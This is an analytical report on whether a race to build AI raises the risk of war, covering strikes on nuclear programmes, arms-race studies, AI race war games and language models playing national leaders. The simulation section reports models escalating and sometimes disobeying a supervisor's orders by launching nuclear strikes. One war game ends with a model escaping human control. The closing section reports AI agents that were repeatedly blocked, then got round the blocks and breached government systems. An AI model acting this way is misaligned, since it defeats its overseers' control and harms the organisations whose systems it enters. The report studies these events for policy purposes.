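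Researchers still disagree about whether the attack on Iraq's Osiraq reactor delayed an Iraqi bomb. *The Begin Doctrine*, from the Israeli security institute INSS, credits the raids on Iraq and Syria with delays much longer than the time needed to rebuild. In *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq*, Reiter doubts that the attack on Iraq succeeded, partly because the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium.

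Braut-Hegghammer, in *Revisiting Osirak*, used new Iraqi sources and found that the raid forced Iraq onto a slower technical route but also led it to start a secret weapons programme where none had existed. Ten years later, Iraq was close to building a bomb. Her account seems the most convincing, because it explains both the lost reactor and the effort that followed. It also means that Israel's success depended on luck, since the Iraqi programme was interrupted by the 1991 Gulf War, which began because Iraq had invaded Kuwait.

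The raid did not lead to a war between Israel and Iraq, which was already fighting Iran. Libya wanted to retaliate by bombing Dimona, Israel's main nuclear site, but according to Fuhrmann neither Iraq nor the Soviet Union showed much interest in helping.

In 2007, Israel asked President George W. Bush to bomb a secret reactor that Syria was building at al-Kibar with North Korean help. Bush thought the mission would be easy but refused, because he expected an unannounced attack on a sovereign country to cause "severe blowback". Israel then carried out the bombing on its own, before the reactor had started operating. Syria bulldozed the remains and never rebuilt the reactor.

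No war followed there either, and few leaders condemned the attack. Secrecy probably helped. Israel did not publicly admit the raid until 2018, and the Syrian government denied having a reactor, so it could hardly justify retaliating for the loss of one. The victim of sabotage against an AI project might also be able to deny the loss and avoid retaliating, provided that the damage was not visible in satellite images.

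### Iran in 2025 and 2026

Iran was a much harder target. It had several enrichment plants, one of them under a mountain at Fordow. By June 2025 it also had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, according to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S. War on Iran* (2026), and it could quickly have enriched this to the 90 per cent used in weapons. CSIS's *Damage to Iran’s Nuclear Program* notes that the IAEA had found Iran in breach of its non-proliferation obligations hours before Israel attacked. But the agency had not seen evidence of an organised weapons programme.

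Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025. It lacked a bomb that could reach the plant at Fordow, so the United States joined in nine days later. Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025) reports an estimate by the Institute for Science and International Security that the strikes disabled every centrifuge installed at Iran's three enrichment sites. Five months after the war, the institute saw little significant activity at the main sites.

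Iran kept most of its enriched uranium in canisters about the size of a scuba tank, which are easy to move. In March 2026 the IAEA's director thought a little over 200 kilograms lay underground at Isfahan, enough for about five warheads if Iran enriched it further. Nobody outside Iran could account for all the rest.

Inspectors had planned to visit a newly declared enrichment plant at Isfahan on the day the bombing started, and they have never seen it. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency did not know in November 2026 exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material. Iran has also kept inspectors out of all the sites that Israel and the United States bombed in 2025. The attack therefore delayed the programme by an unknown amount of time, and the attackers lost much of their knowledge of it.

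The first attack started a war that lasted 12 days. A second war began on 28 February 2026, two days after a round of talks in Geneva ended without a deal, and had lasted three months by early June. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports that the second war included new strikes on nuclear facilities. Iran also attacked data centres during that war.

Assessments of the second campaign differ. The IAEA made no major changes to its view of Iran's programme after three months of fighting (The Algemeiner, *First IAEA Report on Iran’s Nuclear Program Since February Shows Little Change*, 2026). The Institute for Science and International Security concluded that the strikes had badly set back Iran's ability to build a weapon by wrecking facilities and killing key staff (Vilches Arguello, *US, Israel Cripple Iran’s Nuclear Weaponization Work, New Report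 Shows*, 2026). Both could be right, since the IAEA mainly tracks nuclear material and the institute looked at the work of turning it into a bomb.

Iran's case is more worrying than Iraq's or Syria's. If an attack damages a programme without ending it, the attacker must decide again whether to attack, with worse information. Iran's attackers chose war a second time within nine months.

### Attacks that leaders rejected

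The United States had the only nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and some Americans wanted to use them before the Soviet Union could catch up. Others called for a preventive attack in the early 1950s, when the Soviet arsenal was still small. President Harry Truman's advisers considered and rejected the idea in NSC-68, a 1950 review of national strategy. They doubted that an atomic attack would make Moscow surrender or stop the Soviet army from overrunning Western Europe. They also thought many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant. Truman's successor, Eisenhower, had formally ruled out preventive war by early 1955.

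The American monopoly on nuclear weapons is the closest historical match for the danger that Burdette and Demelash rank highest, an attack to preserve a monopoly. The United States alone had the most powerful weapon ever built and faced a hostile, authoritarian rival, but it let the monopoly lapse rather than attack.

Fuhrmann recounts that President John F. Kennedy seriously considered using force against China's nuclear program in the early 1960s, and that the options included tactical nuclear weapons and sabotage by agents from Taiwan. Kennedy's envoy sounded out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, who was not interested in helping. Officials believed the military consequences of an attack would be too severe. By 1964, a State Department study had concluded that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance of power enough to justify the risk. That autumn, President Lyndon Johnson's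 advisers decided against an unprovoked attack, and China tested its first bomb in October.

After Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border in March 1969, the Soviet Union threatened China, which by then had nuclear weapons. A Soviet diplomat asked an American official how the United States would react to a strike on Chinese nuclear sites. Historians disagree about whether Soviet leaders meant to attack or only wanted to frighten China into negotiating. Either way, they had good reasons to hold back, because the United States made clear that it would not support them, some Chinese weapons might survive, and an attack could have started a huge land war.

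China agreed to talks, so the threat may have worked, and a defender of MAIM could cite it as a success against a nuclear power. But Chinese leaders feared that the talks were cover for a surprise attack. They left Beijing in October and put their forces, including the nuclear ones, on alert. Such a threat can therefore lead to a nuclear alert even if the state making it does not intend to attack.

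The leaders in these cases all doubted that an attack would solve the problem without unacceptable consequences. Moral objections mattered too, at least in Washington. Kennedy's interest in attacking China suggests that restraint was far from guaranteed, and he might have attacked if an adviser had offered him a reliable, low-risk plan.

### Whether arms races lead to war

An AI race might also raise the risk of war by worsening a hostile relationship, even if no state attacks another's AI programme. Political scientists have studied this for conventional arms races by checking whether military disputes, which range from threats to clashes, were more likely to become wars when they followed an arms race.

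Michael Wallace found in 1979 that disputes were far more likely to escalate to war when the states involved were in an arms race. Critics objected that he had not published his measure of arms races and that it could mistake one country's build-up for a race. He had also counted each world war as many separate cases, which supplied much of his evidence. Paul Diehl repeated the test in 1983. He counted an arms race only if both sides had raised military spending by an average of at least 8 per cent a year for three years, and he found no clear relationship between arms races and escalation. Sample (1997), in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, tried several measures and sets of disputes and found a positive link in all of them. The figures for Sample below use Diehl's measure and disputes between major states.

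| Study | Disputes | Became wars after an arms race | Became wars without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 99 | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl | 86 | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) |
| Sample | 257 | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |

Sample's result is the best of the three. Diehl's study had only 13 disputes that followed arms races, too few to rule out either a large effect or none. But even in Sample's data, nearly three-quarters of the disputes that followed an arms race did not escalate to war. Because these studies start from disputes, they leave out arms races that never produced one, so they cannot be used to estimate how likely an arms race is to end in war.

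It is also unclear whether arms races cause wars. Countries that expect to fight each other buy weapons, so arms races would be correlated with wars even if they did not cause them. Suppose 100 pairs of hostile states each have a 30 per cent chance of war, and 400 calmer pairs each have a 5 per cent chance. If 60 of the hostile pairs and 40 of the calmer pairs race, and racing has no effect on the chance of war, the 100 racing pairs will still have about 20 wars (20 per cent), while the 400 others will have about 30 (7.5 per cent). This gap is close to the one Sample found. Because of this problem, Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, called for research that could separate a direct effect from an indirect or spurious one.

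Benmelech and Monteiro (2025), in *Military Spending and War*, studied 161 countries over 75 years. They compared each country with itself over time, controlling for worldwide trends and recent fighting, and found no significant short-run link between military spending and conflict. A 12 per cent rise in spending, about a typical yearly change, was associated with a 2 per cent fall in the likelihood of conflict ten years later. That is a fall of roughly half a percentage point, since countries in the data are in conflict about a quarter of the time.

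They argue that countries spend more when they expect war, which should make spending look more dangerous than it is, so the true effect is probably even more favourable to peace. This is reasonable, but other biases could work in the opposite direction. For example, countries that grow richer may both spend more on arms and fight less.

The fall in conflict also came mainly from civil wars. Benmelech and Monteiro found no significant effect on direct conflict between pairs of countries. Joint spending was associated with less conflict when they included indirect cases, such as one country supporting another's enemies, but that sample had only 61 conflicts. They also found that higher spending makes wars deadlier. A 12 per cent rise accompanied 1.8 per cent more battle deaths a year.

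These findings conflict less with Sample's than they may seem to, because military spending can rise without an arms race and most of the conflicts in the newer data are small civil wars. It would be too strong to combine the two into a single number, but a fair guess is that arms races between hostile major powers raise the risk of war somewhat, by less than the raw difference of 18 percentage points in Sample's data.

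### How far the record applies to AI

In these cases, Israel and the United States bombed only weaker states without nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann describes three attacks on nuclear-armed states' programmes that were considered but not carried out: by the United States on the Soviet Union, by the Soviet Union on China, and by Libya on Israel. The only attack on such a state in his survey came during the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraq fired missiles at Dimona and missed. Israel's raids on Iraq and Syria are therefore a poor guide to how likely China or the United States is to bomb the other's data centres.

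Three cases of restraint are not much evidence, though. Even if each had carried a one-in-five chance of attack, the chance that all three would pass peacefully would have been about half.

The AI industries of the United States and China also look more like Iran's nuclear programme than Iraq's. Both industries have many sites, a large skilled workforce and the ability to rebuild. In *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a 2011 policy brief, Braut-Hegghammer argues that a strike may persuade a state with a very young programme to give it up, but can lead a state with an advanced programme to recover quickly and try harder. A trained AI model would be even harder to destroy than Iran's canisters of uranium, because its owner can copy it.

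Civilian use is another difference, though one of degree. Osirak was officially a civilian reactor, and Iraq bombed an Iranian reactor meant to generate electricity, but few people outside those countries depended on either. A large data centre may serve hospitals, banks and foreign customers, so an attack would do more harm to bystanders and probably bring more condemnation.

The strongest reason to expect less restraint over AI is that the stakes could be higher. China's bomb in 1964 made it harder to attack but did not let it dominate the United States, and Johnson's advisers were willing to accept that. A government that expected a rival's superintelligence to leave it defenceless would face a much larger loss, and no leader in the nuclear cases gave up a chance to prevent a loss that large.

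The arms race studies apply even less directly to AI. Countries usually build warships or missiles because they fear another country, so an arms race is a sign of hostility. Because companies build data centres largely to make money, rapid growth in AI spending is weaker evidence of a coming war than equally rapid growth in military budgets.

None of this research measures the effect of a faster technology, but the nuclear cases suggest one way pace could matter. Fuhrmann and Kreps found that attacks delayed programmes most when they came well before the threat was imminent, which is also when they are hardest to justify. If AI projects passed from seemingly harmless to unstoppable within a year, a government would have little time in which an attack looked both justified and useful. It might then do nothing, as most governments have done, or attack earlier, on weaker evidence than Israel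 had about Osirak.

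## War games and simulations of an AI race

No government has yet had to decide what to do about a rival on the verge of AGI, so researchers have asked people, and more recently AI models, to act out the decision. In a war game, players take the parts of governments or companies and choose their moves under set rules, and a referee usually decides the consequences. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) sorts war games by size. In a decision game, players spend an hour or two answering questions about a scenario. Tabletop exercises take longer, and full-scale games can run for more than a week.

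A war game can reveal sequences of events that its designers had not considered, and it lets researchers hear how players justify their choices. It cannot give the probability of war. If war breaks out in 12 of 40 games, the rate is about 30 per cent only for those rules and those players. Another 400 games would make that figure more precise, but they would not help if the referee was wrong about how Beijing reacts to an export ban.

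### Intelligence Rising

The best-documented game about an AI race is Intelligence Rising, a tabletop exercise that Gruetzemacher and his co-authors helped to design. Its standard version has four teams, two playing the American and Chinese governments and two playing technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. On each turn, which represents about two years, a team chooses up to two policy actions of almost any kind and divides its research effort among lines of work towards AGI. All the teams commit at once, and they may keep their choices secret. The referee decides what happens, using dice and each team's scores for soft, military and cyber power. If a team deploys the most advanced AI, another dice roll determines whether it is safe.

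Gruetzemacher and colleagues analysed 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. In "quite a few", the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader from finishing. Players used nuclear weapons in a few games. In around a third of the most recent games, China invaded Taiwan and took over its main chip factories, mostly to get the chips. Losing those factories slowed American AI development but did not stop it.

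The study gives no overall rate of conflict, and one would be hard to reconstruct. The referees filled in a record for only 17 of the 43 games and relied heavily on memory for the rest. They also use "attack" broadly. Their example of an attack by a losing side is a cyber operation by China and Tencent against Alphabet's project, and such an operation might not lead to war.

The game is a poor test of Burdette and Demelash's judgment that a state trying to keep a monopoly on AGI was more likely to attack than a state trying to prevent one. These attacks by the runner-up seem to contradict it, but the game usually ends around when someone deploys the most advanced AI, so players rarely hold a monopoly while a rival catches up.

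The referees now think that, to keep the peace, it is critical for the two sides to agree in advance that whoever wins will leave the other's government and values alone. Without such an agreement, a rival's deployment looks like a threat to the state's existence, and the losing players tend to feel justified in attacking. The players found no reliable way around this commitment problem. Few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop advanced AI jointly, and defections from those agreements were common. The rules may have encouraged defection slightly, since in some games the referee privately asked each party whether it wished to cheat.

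Secrecy also seems to have added to the instability. The referees noticed that a build-up of military power was sometimes less destabilising than a build-up of cyber power, perhaps because players could see the military build-up but not the cyber one. If that holds outside the game, a government that wants to reassure its rival would do well to be open about its cyber forces, though most governments would be very unlikely to agree to that.

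TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a game in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. An hour in, the American team blocked all chip exports to China. Gruetzemacher, who was moderating, told the players that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. Because the link between the ban and an invasion came from the moderator, it is evidence that a specialist finds the sequence plausible, but it does not show how the Chinese government would respond.

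The Paris players never fought that war. In the game's version of 2027, one team deployed a model without being sure it was safe, and the model escaped human control and wiped out humanity. The staff of the non-profit behind the game expect very powerful AI within a few years and think it is likely to be dangerous. According to TIME, they built those beliefs into the rules. Gruetzemacher told the magazine that he wanted players to leave with "a more visceral sense of how fast things can go catastrophically wrong". That aim is reasonable for a teaching exercise, but it makes the game's catastrophes weaker evidence of how a real AI race would go.

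Exercises with serving officials would be more informative. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Joe Biden, told TIME that the White House began planning for AGI in 2022. Officials from several departments met in the Situation Room and played out possible American and Chinese moves against each other. The details are classified, and Sullivan would not disclose how the exercises ended.

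### RAND's crisis exercises

In RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises, players simulate a single meeting of the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, a group of senior officials who advise the president. Someone playing the national security adviser leads the discussion. The committee has to recommend a response to a scenario that, according to RAND, is both an acute crisis for the United States and a sign that the world is heading toward a future transformed by AI.

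By October 2025 the team had run 52 sessions using nine scenarios, totaling more than 1,400 player hours, according to RAND's Rich Girven. Sessions last two hours, so each had about 13 players on average. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI now puts the number of simulations in the hundreds.

The result most relevant to war comes from a RAND scenario. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) found that players who saw a first-mover advantage in AGI wanted a more aggressive response. Bargaining theory would predict this, although an aggressive response need not be military. It is also unclear whether the belief led to the preference or the reverse, because RAND did not assign beliefs to players at random, and people who favour tough policies towards China may be quicker to believe that coming first matters.

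*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of another crisis scenario, played by the same kind of committee. Repeating a scenario with new players helps to separate the effect of the situation from the effect of a few forceful personalities, but four runs are too few to estimate how often a committee would choose a given response.

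The larger limitation is that all the participants are advising the same president. A session can show what American officials might recommend and where they would disagree, but not how Beijing would respond, so it reveals little about escalation, which depends on both sides. *AI National Security Scenarios* came out of a looser, full-day exercise that the think tank CIGI ran with Canada's Privy Council Office in spring 2025. It explores a range of possible futures for AI and how they might affect security, and its findings are preliminary.

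### Language models as national leaders

Rivera and colleagues (2024) put language models in charge of invented countries and let them negotiate trade deals, send messages, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons, while another model worked out the consequences. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), every model in that study escalated at first, though peaceful actions were more common than hostile ones and nuclear use was rare. Simulations in 2025 with 12 newer models gave similar results, and the models sometimes disobeyed a supervisor's orders by launching nuclear strikes.

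*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) simulated a much more elaborate crisis. Three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do and then secretly chose its actual move. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

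Over 21 games and 329 turns, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of games and threatened a strategic nuclear attack in 76 per cent. Three games reached full strategic nuclear war. Gemini chose it deliberately in one. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose a slightly less extreme option, which a rule simulating accidents escalated to full strategic war. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing badly.

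GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a time limit. Payne cautions that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, which may explain part of the difference.

Two later studies make the 95 per cent figure look much less general. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to recommend a response from a fixed set in each of 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. They varied the country and the wording, asked every question five times and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, each model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of its answers and threatening to use them in 8 to 22 per cent.

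In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) had nine models advise a nuclear-armed country on its last move against an opponent that had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate. Launching guaranteed victory, and the prompt did not mention civilians. Launch rates ranged from 0 to 100 per cent across combinations of model, scenario and language, each run 30 times. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of runs when it was already winning and the prompt was in English, but never when the prompt was in Japanese.

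All three studies included GPT-5.2, which makes it possible to see how much depends on the design.

| Study | What GPT-5.2 had to do | How often it chose nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Payne | Play a whole crisis against another model or itself | 64% of games (tactical weapons) |
| Jensen and colleagues | Pick one of five responses to a described crisis | Under 2% of answers |
| Touchent | Make the last move against a defenceless opponent | 93–100% of runs |

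Part of the gap between the first two rows arises because each game includes many decisions. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns with two players, or 31 decisions. If each decision carried an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, a little under half of the games would include it at some point, which is far above 2 per cent but well below 95 per cent. The rest of the gap presumably comes from the set-up, because Payne's models had to win a contest against an opponent who was also escalating, while Jensen's only had to give advice.

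These experiments test AI as an adviser or commander. They do not test whether an AI race causes war, because they start with a crisis already under way and do not include decisions about how fast to develop AI. They are relevant because a race could lead to hasty military use of AI. Jensen and colleagues note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but models could still shape the analysis those people receive.

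On that narrower question, the models' inconsistency is more worrying than any single rate of nuclear use. All five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. On 24 per cent, the same model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something non-nuclear in others. An officer who asked only once would not see this inconsistency. Armed forces could discover it by testing a model properly before they used it, though Brundage expects them to skimp on this kind of step in a race.

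Treating the models as stand-ins for human leaders would be a mistake. Payne suggests that they may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962. Jensen and colleagues also describe an earlier US-China war game, without nuclear options, in which models could be more aggressive than national security experts. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) compares students with six language models, using the same briefing and options for both in several crises, including one involving the United States, China and Taiwan. Such comparisons can show where models differ from people, although students are also imperfect stand-ins for heads of state.

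### How far the results agree

In the exercises with human players, belief in a decisive first-mover advantage went with more aggressive choices. RAND's players held this belief to different degrees, while Intelligence Rising more or less built it into the game. The human and machine games also suggest that players take bigger risks near the end. The runner-up in Intelligence Rising tended to attack when the leader was about to finish, and GPT-5.2 became far more dangerous when it faced a deadline.

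The final turn of a game is artificial, however, because a player who attacks then does not face the retaliation, sanctions and public anger that a real government would. But a government might feel that it faced something like a last turn if it believed that a rival would have superintelligence by the spring and that nothing could be done afterwards, and the games are most useful as a warning about that belief.

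Some of the agreement also comes from the scripts. In every one of Payne's games about a rising and a declining power, models talked about acting before the balance of power shifted. But the scenario given to at least some of them included the line "this opportunity may not come again", so the result is weaker support for the theory of preventive war than it may seem. Similarly, power is a way to win in Intelligence Rising, so it is not surprising that players tried to accumulate it.

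The choice of players also affects the results. At least 39 of the 43 Intelligence Rising games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so, and five took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI risk is common. These players probably take AGI more seriously than most governments do, which would make attacks more common in the game than in reality. They were also mostly young, well-educated Europeans and North Americans. They portrayed China consistently, and as at least as careful about AI safety as the United States. This portrayal may be accurate, but it is a Western guess about Chinese behaviour.

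Player selection does not fully explain the results. Many of the players worried about unsafe AI, and the referee almost always offered the team about to deploy it a chance to wait, but no team delayed deployment over an imminent safety concern. The pressure of the race seems to have outweighed the players' concerns, unless they gambled because nobody could really get hurt. A military war game of a Taiwan invasion also lacks real stakes, but its designers can check facts such as the range of a missile. Designers of an AI race game have no way to check how much power AGI would give the country that built it.

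These exercises do not compare a fast race with a slow one under the same rules, which is their main gap for a decision about the pace of AI. Intelligence Rising's designers made AI progress in the game faster than they expected it to be in reality, partly to surprise the players, but later found the faster version closer to reality than their own estimates. A better experiment would randomly assign groups to a fast or slow version of the same game and count the attacks in each.

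Measuring the effect of speed would take many games. If the losing side attacked in 20 per cent of slow games and 30 per cent of fast ones, researchers would need about 290 games at each speed to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Intelligence Rising produced 43 games in nearly four years. RAND has run enough sessions to suggest that such numbers are possible, but it would have to add a team playing China. Language models could play all 580 games quickly and cheaply, but the results would show how language models, rather than people, respond to a faster race.

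## Observed attacks on data centres and near misses between states

Players in a war game know that nobody will get hurt, but in 2026 there were also real events to study. Iran bombed commercial data centres, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship because of a chatbot's mistake, and AI agents being tested broke into a foreign government's computers. The strikes show that a country at war may treat data centres as targets, and the ship incident shows that a military can prepare to act on an AI error before anyone checks it. None of these events shows that racing to develop AI causes war.

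### Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centres

Iranian Shahed drones hit two Amazon cloud data centres in the United Arab Emirates before sunrise on 1 March 2026, the day after Iran's second war with Israel and the United States began. RUSI, a British defence think tank, reports in its commentary *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* that debris from a nearby strike damaged a third Amazon site, in Bahrain, and that nobody had used physical force against public cloud infrastructure before. Kahn (2026), in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, reports that all three sites went offline, interrupting banking, payments, delivery apps and business software across the region.

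Iran's Fars News Agency said that Iran had deliberately targeted the Bahrain site "to identify the role of these centers" in supporting enemy forces and intelligence services. This seems to conflict with RUSI's account of falling debris, and Iran may have been taking credit for an accident. The strikes in the Emirates were very probably deliberate, since the drones are accurate and a data centre is a large target.

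Bombing a data centre also reveals little about what it does, unless the attacker can see which military systems stop working afterwards. The two RUSI analysts think it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether American or Israeli forces were using these sites. Iran had some reason to suspect that they were, because AWS hosts the US military's Maven Smart System. News organisations had also reported that American forces used Anthropic's Claude, which runs on AWS, to identify targets and simulate battles during the strikes on Iran. AWS would not comment on Iran's claim, and it is not known whether the attacks interrupted any military computing.

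RUSI suggests that Iran also wanted to harm the Gulf states, which had spent heavily to attract American technology companies. The drone strikes made these states look riskier to invest in, and the outages made ordinary people feel the effects of the war. After the attacks, another Iranian news agency published a list of "legitimate targets" that included the offices and infrastructure of Google, Microsoft and Nvidia.

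These are ordinary wartime motives. The strikes did not start the war, and Iran was not trying to stop an AI project. The strikes are good evidence that data centres can be targets, but we can learn almost nothing from them about whether fear of a rival's AI would lead a state to attack in peacetime. The United States was already attacking Iran, which had much less to lose than China would have.

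AI helped make the sites worth attacking. As armed forces run more of their work on commercial computers, an enemy has more reason to attack those computers. Kahn quotes Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, who expects such attacks to become more common as AI grows more important, and not only in the Middle East. Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher at King's College London, thinks such attacks could also widen a war. A country fighting remotely controlled drones might strike the computers that guide them, even if those computers were in a third country.

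The strikes also bear on MAIM, which assumes that data centres are easy to disrupt. Winter-Levy's observation that an attacker can take a site offline by destroying some of its cooling equipment, without touching the servers, supports that assumption. AWS advised its customers to move their work to other regions, but a large training run would be harder to move than a bank's payment system because the run needs a great many chips in one place. Iran's success in disrupting payments therefore does not show how long a similar attack would delay a frontier model.

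A data centre's location may matter more than it used to. The planned Stargate campus in Abu Dhabi would be the largest AI facility outside the United States, and Iran has shown that it can hit large buildings in the Emirates. A rival might also think an attack there would be less likely to bring nuclear retaliation than one on Virginia or Texas.

Analysts have mostly responded by proposing ways to protect data centres. Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy in the Biden White House, suggested that data centres in the Middle East might need missile defences. RUSI wants governments to find out which essential services depend on which data centres, and to decide whether foreign owners must protect their buildings. MAIM's supporters want states to avoid protecting AI projects too heavily. Either measure would make that advice harder to follow, since a data centre left open to Chinese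 sabotage may also be open to cheap Iranian drones.

The law gives data centres limited protection. A data centre that serves only civilians is not a lawful target, but one that is also used for military work can be, if the military benefit outweighs the civilian harm. An attacker can rarely judge this, because cloud companies do not publish lists of their customers and can move work from one building to another. If other states copied Iran's reasoning, they could find a pretext for attacking almost any large cloud site.

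### The false report about a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, while the United States was at war with Iran, an American intelligence report falsely claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme (Lillis and Cohen, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, CNN, 2026).

Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) recounts how an analyst at US Special Operations Command entered intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot. The intelligence had come from the command's Pacific headquarters in Hawaii. The chatbot combined it with public sources and classified signals intelligence, and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, and circulated it.

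The second use of AI may have done as much harm as the first, because commanders are used to trusting documents in that format. Someone who would have questioned a chatbot's answer might accept the same claim in an official report.

The military nearly acted on the report. Aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board the ship when officials took a closer look, found that the chatbot had made a mistake and called off the operation.

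This account rests on three anonymous sources. According to Brittiney V's blog post *“Entirely False” Cargo Identification* (2026), two of them told CNN about the boarding party and two about the aircraft, with one describing both. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. The cargo's identity matters because mistaking an industrial pump for a centrifuge part would be a much more understandable error than mistaking furniture for nuclear components.

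One source said that the report "almost started a war", and many headlines repeated the claim. Campbell (2026), in *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China*, wrote that the United States had nearly attacked the ship, although CNN described a plan to intercept it. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, argued that the incident could have led to human extinction. The Jerusalem Post's headline, *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*, fits the evidence better.

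American forces have stopped ships with Chinese cargo without starting a war. In November 2025, special operations forces boarded a ship travelling from China to Iran, seized material with possible military uses and let the ship continue, according to the news agency ANI. On 21 April 2026, Trump announced that American forces had intercepted a ship carrying what he called a gift from China to Iran. China denied this and said the vessel was a foreign container ship, according to ThreatCluster's *Scmp US Intercepts Chinese Ship Allegedly Carrying Aid for Iran* (2026). Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing the following month.

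The incident with the ship in CNN's story could have become more dangerous, because the boarding party would have expected to find nuclear components and the crew might have resisted. Even so, several more things would have had to go wrong for a boarding to lead to war. If one such boarding in 50 led to a deadly clash, and one such clash in 50 led to war, the boarding would have carried a 1 in 2,500 chance of war. These odds are invented, but they illustrate how a ship can come close to being boarded without states coming close to war. The mistake still matters, because 100 boardings with the same odds would carry about a 4 per cent risk of war.

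It is less clear that the rush to adopt AI caused the error. Ynet notes that the American military and intelligence agencies are adopting AI faster, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has promised to remove bureaucratic barriers to its use. Relying on an unchecked chatbot answer is the kind of shortcut Brundage expected armed forces in a hurry to take. But the analyst may have been hurrying because of the war with Iran, or may have been careless. Human analysts also make serious mistakes, and nobody has compared their error rate with AI's.

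Faster adoption of AI probably means more errors like this one, because armed forces start using it in intelligence work before they have learned to check it, but faster progress in the models could mean fewer, because a better chatbot might have read the manifest correctly. Slowing AI research would not have prevented this mistake unless it also slowed the military's use of existing chatbots. A rule that someone must check a chatbot's claims before circulating them might have prevented it, however fast AI was being developed or adopted.

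### AI agents in government computers

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task by itself, using tools such as a web browser. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website while researching public spending on medicines during an internal test, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's AI agent breached an Australian government system* (2026). The site publishes statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent had repeatedly been blocked and had looked for ways around the blocks. ABC News' *'Extreme concern': OpenAI agent hacked Australian public health website, prime minister says* (2026) reports that the agent reached non-public files and wrote files to an internal server. OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to patient records.

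OpenAI found the intrusion in August during a review that followed its agents' July attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. The review found that the company's agents had also breached the New South Wales crime statistics bureau and the Victorian health department (Smalley and Greig, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*). On 2 October, OpenAI disclosed another hack of an Australian agency (ABC News, 2026, *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia*).

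OpenAI's agents also tried and failed to break into the US Education Department's website, and took data from the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. InternetUA's Ukrainian report *OpenAI повідомила уряди про злами, які здійснили її ШІ-агенти* (2026) says that OpenAI found no unauthorised access or compromised accounts in the last two cases. *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that former officials had warned in August that autonomous agents might intrude on government systems by accident.

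Albanese treated the Medicare breach as a company's failure rather than a hostile act by the United States. He complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company had taken too long to tell Australia and had then done so by emailing a general government inbox. Australia began a forensic investigation and, according to InternetUA, considered new legislation and law enforcement action. OpenAI apologised on 29 September and promised money for cyber defences and a local response task force (The Straits Times, *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust*, 2026).

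Australia is an American ally, and OpenAI admitted what had happened. China might react differently to the same intrusion. Its security staff would see an American company's software trying one way after another to get past their defences, then leaving files on an internal server, much as a spy would when installing a back door. They would not know that the agent was trying to answer a harmless question. Washington could say that the intrusion was an accident, but it would say the same if it had ordered the attack. The American military's use of commercial AI models would make the denial harder to believe.

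An intrusion into a statistics website would be very unlikely to start a war, since governments tolerate a lot of spying. The danger would be greater if an agent got into a power grid or a military network during a crisis, when the victim was already looking for signs of an attack.

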